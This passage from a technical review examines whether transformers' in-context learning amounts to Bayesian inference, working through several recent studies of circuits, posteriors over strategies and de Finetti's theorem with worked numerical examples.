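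The theory also predicted when one head would not be enough. If the hidden state moves to each other state with probability 0.4, it stays the same only 20% of the time, so a token is evidence for its state now but against that state one step later. The correction therefore has to change sign with each step, which one head can't do because attention weights can't be negative. Transformers with one head did worse on sources of this kind, while those with two heads, whose value vectors pointed in opposite directions, reached the predicted solution.

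Here, researchers used the Bayesian calculation to work out what circuit to look for, so the connection goes beyond agreement between forecasts. But the circuit's attention depends on the distance between tokens rather than on matches between them, so it is not an induction circuit. The model also infers the current state of a single source it learned in training, whereas the dispute about in-context learning is mostly about inferring which source produced the prompt.

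Another limitation of Mess3 is that, in the main example, the belief state contains nothing beyond the next-token forecast, which any good predictor has to produce anyway. The probability that the next token is a equals 0.26 + 0.22 times the belief in state a, so the forecast determines the belief. Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers represent more than the next-token forecast, but evidence for that has to come from sources in which different belief states lead to the same forecast.

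#### Inferring a mixture in three layers

D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent*, studied a hidden variable that changes from prompt to prompt, which is closer to a latent concept. In their sequences, each new token depends on only one of the last m tokens, chosen at random. The table of transition probabilities is the same in every sequence, so the model can store it in its weights. The probability of choosing each lag, or distance back from the new token, varies between sequences, so the model has to infer these probabilities from the prompt.

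Take m = 2 and the familiar table in which a leads to b, b to c and c to a, each with probability 0.8, and every other move has probability 0.1. The prompt is "a a b b c c a". D'Angelo and Flammarion's circuit works like this:

1. **Assign responsibility.** At each token from the third onwards, a layer-1 head attends to the previous two tokens in proportion to how probable each makes the current one. The second b has a b just before it, which gives it a probability of 0.1, and an a two places back, which gives it 0.8. Lag 2 therefore gets 0.8/0.9, or 0.89, of the attention. The first b has an a at both lags, so each gets half.
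2. **Average.** A layer-2 head averages these weights over the prompt, which gives 0.66 for lag 2 and 0.34 for lag 1.
3. **Convert to lag probabilities.** A layer-3 head multiplies the averages by a learned number β and applies softmax. With β = 3.3, lag 2 gets 0.74 and lag 1 gets 0.26. The exact Bayesian estimate for lag 2, with a flat prior, is 0.72.
4. **Predict.** The layer-3 head attends to the last two tokens, c and a, with those weights, and the output matrix applies the stored table. The forecast for a is 0.62, against an exact 0.60.

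If both lags are assumed to be equally likely beforehand, the attention weights in the first step are posterior probabilities, because softmax turns the logarithms of the stored transition probabilities back into probabilities and divides each by their sum, as Bayes' rule requires.

The middle steps amount to one step of mirror descent, an optimisation method that multiplies each weight by an exponential of its gradient and rescales the weights to add up to one. D'Angelo and Flammarion prove that a single step from equal weights matches the Bayesian estimate to first order, so the two are close when the prompt contains little evidence. If the example pattern continues to 23 tokens, the Bayesian estimate for lag 2 rises to 0.90. A step of the same size as before gives 0.99. Keeping β at 3.3 shrinks the step as the prompt grows and gives only 0.77, because an average doesn't reflect the number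 of tokens in it. A few more steps close much of this gap.

That proof concerns a hand-built circuit in a transformer without MLPs. D'Angelo and Flammarion also trained transformers from scratch and report that the trained models' forecasts, attention patterns and learned transition table closely matched those of the hand-built circuit. Deeper models performed about as well as several steps of mirror descent.

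This circuit combines task knowledge stored in the weights with estimation from the prompt, so neither recognition nor estimation fully describes it. However, it contains no induction head, because none of its heads matches the current token to an earlier copy.

#### Precision and ablations in "wind tunnels"

In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) tested how precisely small networks can match a posterior. They call their tasks "Bayesian wind tunnels" because the exact answer is known and there are too many possible sources to memorise. They mainly compared the entropy (uncertainty in bits) of the networks' forecasts with that of the exact Bayesian forecasts.

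In the bijection task, each sequence comes from a new one-to-one mapping between 20 inputs and 20 outputs. The model sees some pairs and predicts the output for a new input. The Bayesian forecast gives equal probability to every output not yet used. After 17 pairs, for example, each of the three remaining outputs has a probability of 1/3. The entropy of a 2.7-million-parameter transformer's predictions differed from that of the Bayesian forecast by an average of 0.003 bits.

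In the hidden Markov task, a header at the start of the prompt gives the source's probabilities, and the model has to track the hidden state. The average error was 0.000075 bits over 20 steps, the length used in training. It rose smoothly to 0.029 bits when the length was extended to 50 steps, which suggests that the model had learned an update it could repeat at each step rather than a calculation specific to one length.

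A third task, associative recall, lists pairs of cues and targets and then asks for the target of one cue. Agarwal and colleagues compared four kinds of network:

| Network | Bijection, error in bits | Hidden Markov model, error in bits | Recall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| MLP | 1.85 | 0.40 | Chance |

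They explain the pattern by dividing Bayesian inference into three operations: accumulating evidence, updating beliefs as the hidden state changes, and retrieving stored information by its content. An induction head performs the third when it matches a cue and copies what followed, so they regard induction as one component of Bayesian inference. The recall task is a weak test of this idea because once the model has found the cue, there is no uncertainty left for Bayes' rule to handle.

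The ablations show that the calculation is spread across the network. In the bijection transformer, removing any one of the six layers increased the error more than tenfold, and one head in the first layer mattered far more than any other. A hidden Markov transformer trained without attention in its top two layers had an error of only 0.0016 bits over 20 steps, but 1.79 bits over 50 steps.

High precision on these tasks reveals less than it seems to. The bijection task has about 2.4 × 10^18 possible mappings, but the model needs only the list of outputs already used. A head that attended to earlier outputs and lowered their logits would be enough, which is copying with the sign reversed. In the hidden Markov task, the header identifies the source, so the model has no concept to identify from examples.

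The precision also varies widely between models. The transformer in the table had about 650 times the error of the better one on the same hidden Markov task, although both had about 2.7 million parameters. The LSTM's failure may not generalise either. Xie and colleagues' LSTMs beat their transformers on data from hidden Markov models, though those data came from five fixed concepts that a network could store in its weights. Agarwal and colleagues limit their conclusions about LSTMs to the training procedure they used.

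### Training as a choice between strategies

Transformers trained on a fixed set of tasks sometimes estimate the task from the prompt even though recognising it as one of the training tasks would give a lower loss. Wurgaft and colleagues explain this by applying Bayes' rule to training itself. Their approach comes from rational analysis, a method in cognitive science that explains behaviour as the best response to the data, given the learner's limitations.

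They treat the recognition and estimation predictors as two competing hypotheses. After N training steps on D tasks, the log odds in favour of recognition are

η = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK

ΔL is how much lower the loss of the recognition predictor is on the training tasks. ΔK is how much more complex that predictor is. Wurgaft and colleagues estimate complexity by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs, and raise it to a power β before taking the difference. The recognition predictor has to store every training task, so its complexity grows with D. The model's forecast is then an average of the two predictors' forecasts, with weights that come from the log odds:

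forecast = σ(η) × recognition + (1 − σ(η)) × estimation

To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, let γ = 1, α = 0.5, ΔL = 0.02 and ΔK = 4. After 10,000 steps, the log odds are 2 − 4 = −2, so recognition has a weight of 0.12. Its weight reaches 0.50 after 40,000 steps and 0.88 after 90,000. The simpler strategy therefore has more weight early, and the more accurate one has more once enough evidence has accumulated. If more tasks double ΔK to 8, the two weights don't become equal until 160,000 steps. More tasks also make the two predictors' forecasts more alike, which reduces ΔL and delays that point further.

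The formula therefore accounts for both the effect of task diversity and the way models can lose their ability to handle new tasks as training continues. Wurgaft and colleagues tested it on linear regression, classification and drawing balls from urns with unknown proportions. They fitted only α, β and γ to transformer forecasts from 11 training runs in a given setting, then also predicted forecasts for combinations of N and D that they had left out of the fit. Across 72 sets of conditions, the formula explained 97% of the variance in regression forecasts on average and agreed with 92% of the transformers' classifications. For the urn task, the rank correlation was 0.97.

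It also made predictions that had not been built in by hand. The time before models returned to recognition increased more than proportionally with the number of tasks, as predicted. Wider MLPs made models favour recognition more, and the fitted complexity penalty fell accordingly. With many tasks, models still drifted slowly towards recognition, which contradicts Raventós and colleagues' report that further training moved such models only towards estimation.

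Part of the good fit comes from the exponent α, which, as in Bigelow and colleagues' formula, doesn't follow from Bayes' rule. Wurgaft and colleagues justify it by pointing to the power laws that researchers observe in training. They acknowledge that the size of a compressed program is a crude guide to how hard a strategy is for a transformer to implement.

Another limitation is that the formula was tested on prompts from training tasks. Its weights depend on training and stay fixed during the prompt, which matters less for these prompts than for unfamiliar ones. Suppose recognition of the two opposite chains has a weight of 99% and estimation has 1%. After "c c c c c", the formula gives another c a probability of only 0.11. A Bayesian who also updated these weights during the prompt would give it 0.63, as calculated earlier. Testing a trained model on prompts from unfamiliar sources would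 show whether it updates its choice of strategy as it reads.

#### A posterior or a race?

The kinetic explanation of the same changes is that circuits compete during training, and one that forms early can hold back the other. Wurgaft and colleagues instead explain the changes by how accurate and how simple each finished strategy is. The two explanations often agree because simple strategies tend to be quick to learn.

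Changing only the speed of learning can distinguish them. When Gibson and colleagues slowed learning of the induction circuit, models needed more chains before the circuit formed, even though ΔL and ΔK were the same. Wurgaft and colleagues could still fit this result with new values of α, β and γ, which they say depend on a network's learning dynamics. A fair test would require fitting those values to ordinary runs and then using the same values to predict the slowed one.

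Random starting weights offer another test. Near Gibson and colleagues' lower threshold, these weights determined whether the induction circuit formed, but the posterior formula gives the same mixture of strategies for every such run. The formula could therefore match the average over runs without describing any single run. A more direct experiment would start one network with a working induction circuit and another with a working recognition circuit, then train both on the same data. The two networks should end up with similar mixtures if only the posterior matters, but if the circuits are in a race, each network should keep favoring the circuit it started with.

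The explanations also differ for very large numbers of tasks. The formula predicts that the recognition predictor will eventually replace the induction circuit as long as it has any advantage in loss, but Gibson and colleagues expect the induction circuit to persist indefinitely once the number of chains exceeds the network's capacity. No finite training run can settle this completely, but the two explanations predict different waiting times for the replacement as the number of chains approaches that capacity.

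One of Wurgaft and colleagues' results suggests that training dynamics matter. Their formula doesn't include the learning-rate schedule, but lowering the learning rate during training changed how well models followed it. They followed it more closely at first, but later moved towards recognition more slowly than it predicted.

#### Inference over weights and inference over concepts

Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) use "Bayesian" in yet another sense in *Phase Transitions in Attention*. They derived a theory of how the first part of an induction circuit forms, using a network with one attention layer that has to output the preceding token at each position. They started from a prior over the network's weights and calculated which attention pattern is most probable given the training data.

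The two competing patterns in this posterior are attending equally to the whole sequence and attending to the preceding token. With softmax attention, the most probable pattern switches abruptly at about 300 training sequences, and the loss drops sharply. With linear attention, which omits the softmax, the preceding-token pattern emerges gradually. These transitions appeared both in networks trained in the usual way and in networks sampled from the posterior.

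This is a Bayesian explanation of why a copying component forms, but it doesn't imply that the component performs Bayesian inference when it reads a prompt. A network whose most probable weights implement literal copying would simply copy. Conversely, a network could track a posterior over concepts in its prompt even if Bayes' rule were a poor description of its training. The word "posterior" therefore needs a statement of what is uncertain and what the evidence is:

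| Work | What is uncertain | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | The concept behind the prompt | The prompt |
| Piotrowski and colleagues | The current hidden state of a known source | The tokens so far |
| Wurgaft and colleagues | The strategy that the network uses | The training data |
| Lavie and colleagues | The attention pattern | The training data |

Lavie and colleagues also distinguish the question of which pattern the posterior favours from the question of whether an optimiser reaches it. The kinetic explanation concerns the second question.

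### Two mechanisms in parallel

The remaining proposal is that a model both infers the source and copies from the prompt, then combines the results in its output. Small transformers can learn separate circuits for the two strategies, and Llama-3.1-8B retained some accuracy on the grid task after Arditi removed its main induction heads. However, this proposal can fit almost any result if a researcher can choose the weight of each mechanism separately for every prompt, since some choice of weights will explain any forecast between those of the two mechanisms.

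A precise version must specify what each mechanism would predict alone and how the network combines the predictions. Suppose that each mechanism alone gives the correct one of two tokens a probability of 0.8. If the network averages these probabilities, the result is still 0.8. But components of a transformer add their outputs in the residual stream, so their effects on the logits may add instead. Adding the logits multiplies the odds, so two mechanisms that each give odds of 4 to 1 together give 16 to 1, or a probability of about 0.94.

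Adding the two mechanisms' logits would be right if their evidence were independent. Both use the same prompt, however, so adding counts the same evidence twice unless later layers correct for this. Prompts on which both mechanisms favour the same token could show whether a model adds or averages, because only adding can make the combined prediction more confident than that of the more confident mechanism.

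The proposal also needs to include a rule for setting the weights. They could stay fixed after training, as in Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, or change as the prompt shows which mechanism predicts better. The proposal should also predict the effect of ablation. If the mechanisms run in parallel, removing one leaves only the other's forecast, unless backup heads restore the missing part. Mechanisms can also work in series, as in Wessel's experiments, where retrieval heads used the rule from a function vector to choose a word to copy. So evidence that a model uses both an inferred rule and copying doesn't show that they run in parallel.

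### Whether "Bayesian" rules anything out

All these proposals face the objection that calling a forecaster Bayesian may say very little. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that if a forecaster's probabilities for an endless sequence don't depend on the order of the observations, there is some prior for which

p(x_1, …, x_n) = ∫ p(x_1 | θ) × … × p(x_n | θ) p(θ) dθ

This is exactly how a Bayesian with that prior would forecast, but the forecaster doesn't need to store a prior or represent a hidden source. Even a copier that takes the result of one coin toss and predicts it forever makes the same forecasts as a Bayesian who is certain that the coin has either two heads or two tails.

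If order matters, a prior is even easier to find. Multiplying a language model's next-token probabilities gives a probability for every possible text, and we could treat that distribution as the model's only concept. The model would then follow Bayes' rule exactly, but with only one concept it would have nothing to infer.

In *Transformers are Bayesian Networks*, Coppola (2026) argues that every transformer with sigmoid activations carries out belief propagation, a method for passing probabilities between connected variables, on a graph that its weights define. He says this holds for any weights, including random ones. But a network with random weights doesn't learn anything useful from its prompt, so a property it shares with trained networks can't explain in-context learning, even if the proof is correct.

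De Finetti's theorem still leaves the Bayesian account testable, since a model's forecasts may depend on the order of the data when they shouldn't. Falck and colleagues designed their experiments to test for this. But passing such a test shows only that some prior fits the forecasts. Wurgaft and colleagues argue that researchers should ask under what assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian. This answers the objection only if researchers choose the assumptions before they see the forecasts they want to explain.

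With small transformers, researchers can take the prior from the training data, as Feder and Urbanke did when they tested whether a transformer would make poor forecasts for an unfamiliar coin. If they had chosen the prior after seeing the forecasts, they could have explained good forecasts just as easily as poor ones.

Researchers can estimate a large language model's prior from one set of prompts and use it to predict the model's behaviour on another. In the earlier example of reversed sentiment labels, each reversed label multiplied the odds by 19, so a switch after five examples implies prior odds of about one in a million. If one label in five is ordinary, each ordinary label cancels a reversed one, and the same prior predicts a switch after about eight examples. If the model needed 30, at least one of the prior and the likelihood would have to be wrong.

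A head that counts labels could pass this test. If the ordinary label starts with 5.7 pseudo-counts and the reversed one with 1, the head also switches after about five examples in the first case and eight in the second. But Bayesian inference and counting predict different curves around the switch. When all the labels are reversed, the sixth example multiplies the odds by 19 under Bayesian inference and by only 7/6 under counting.
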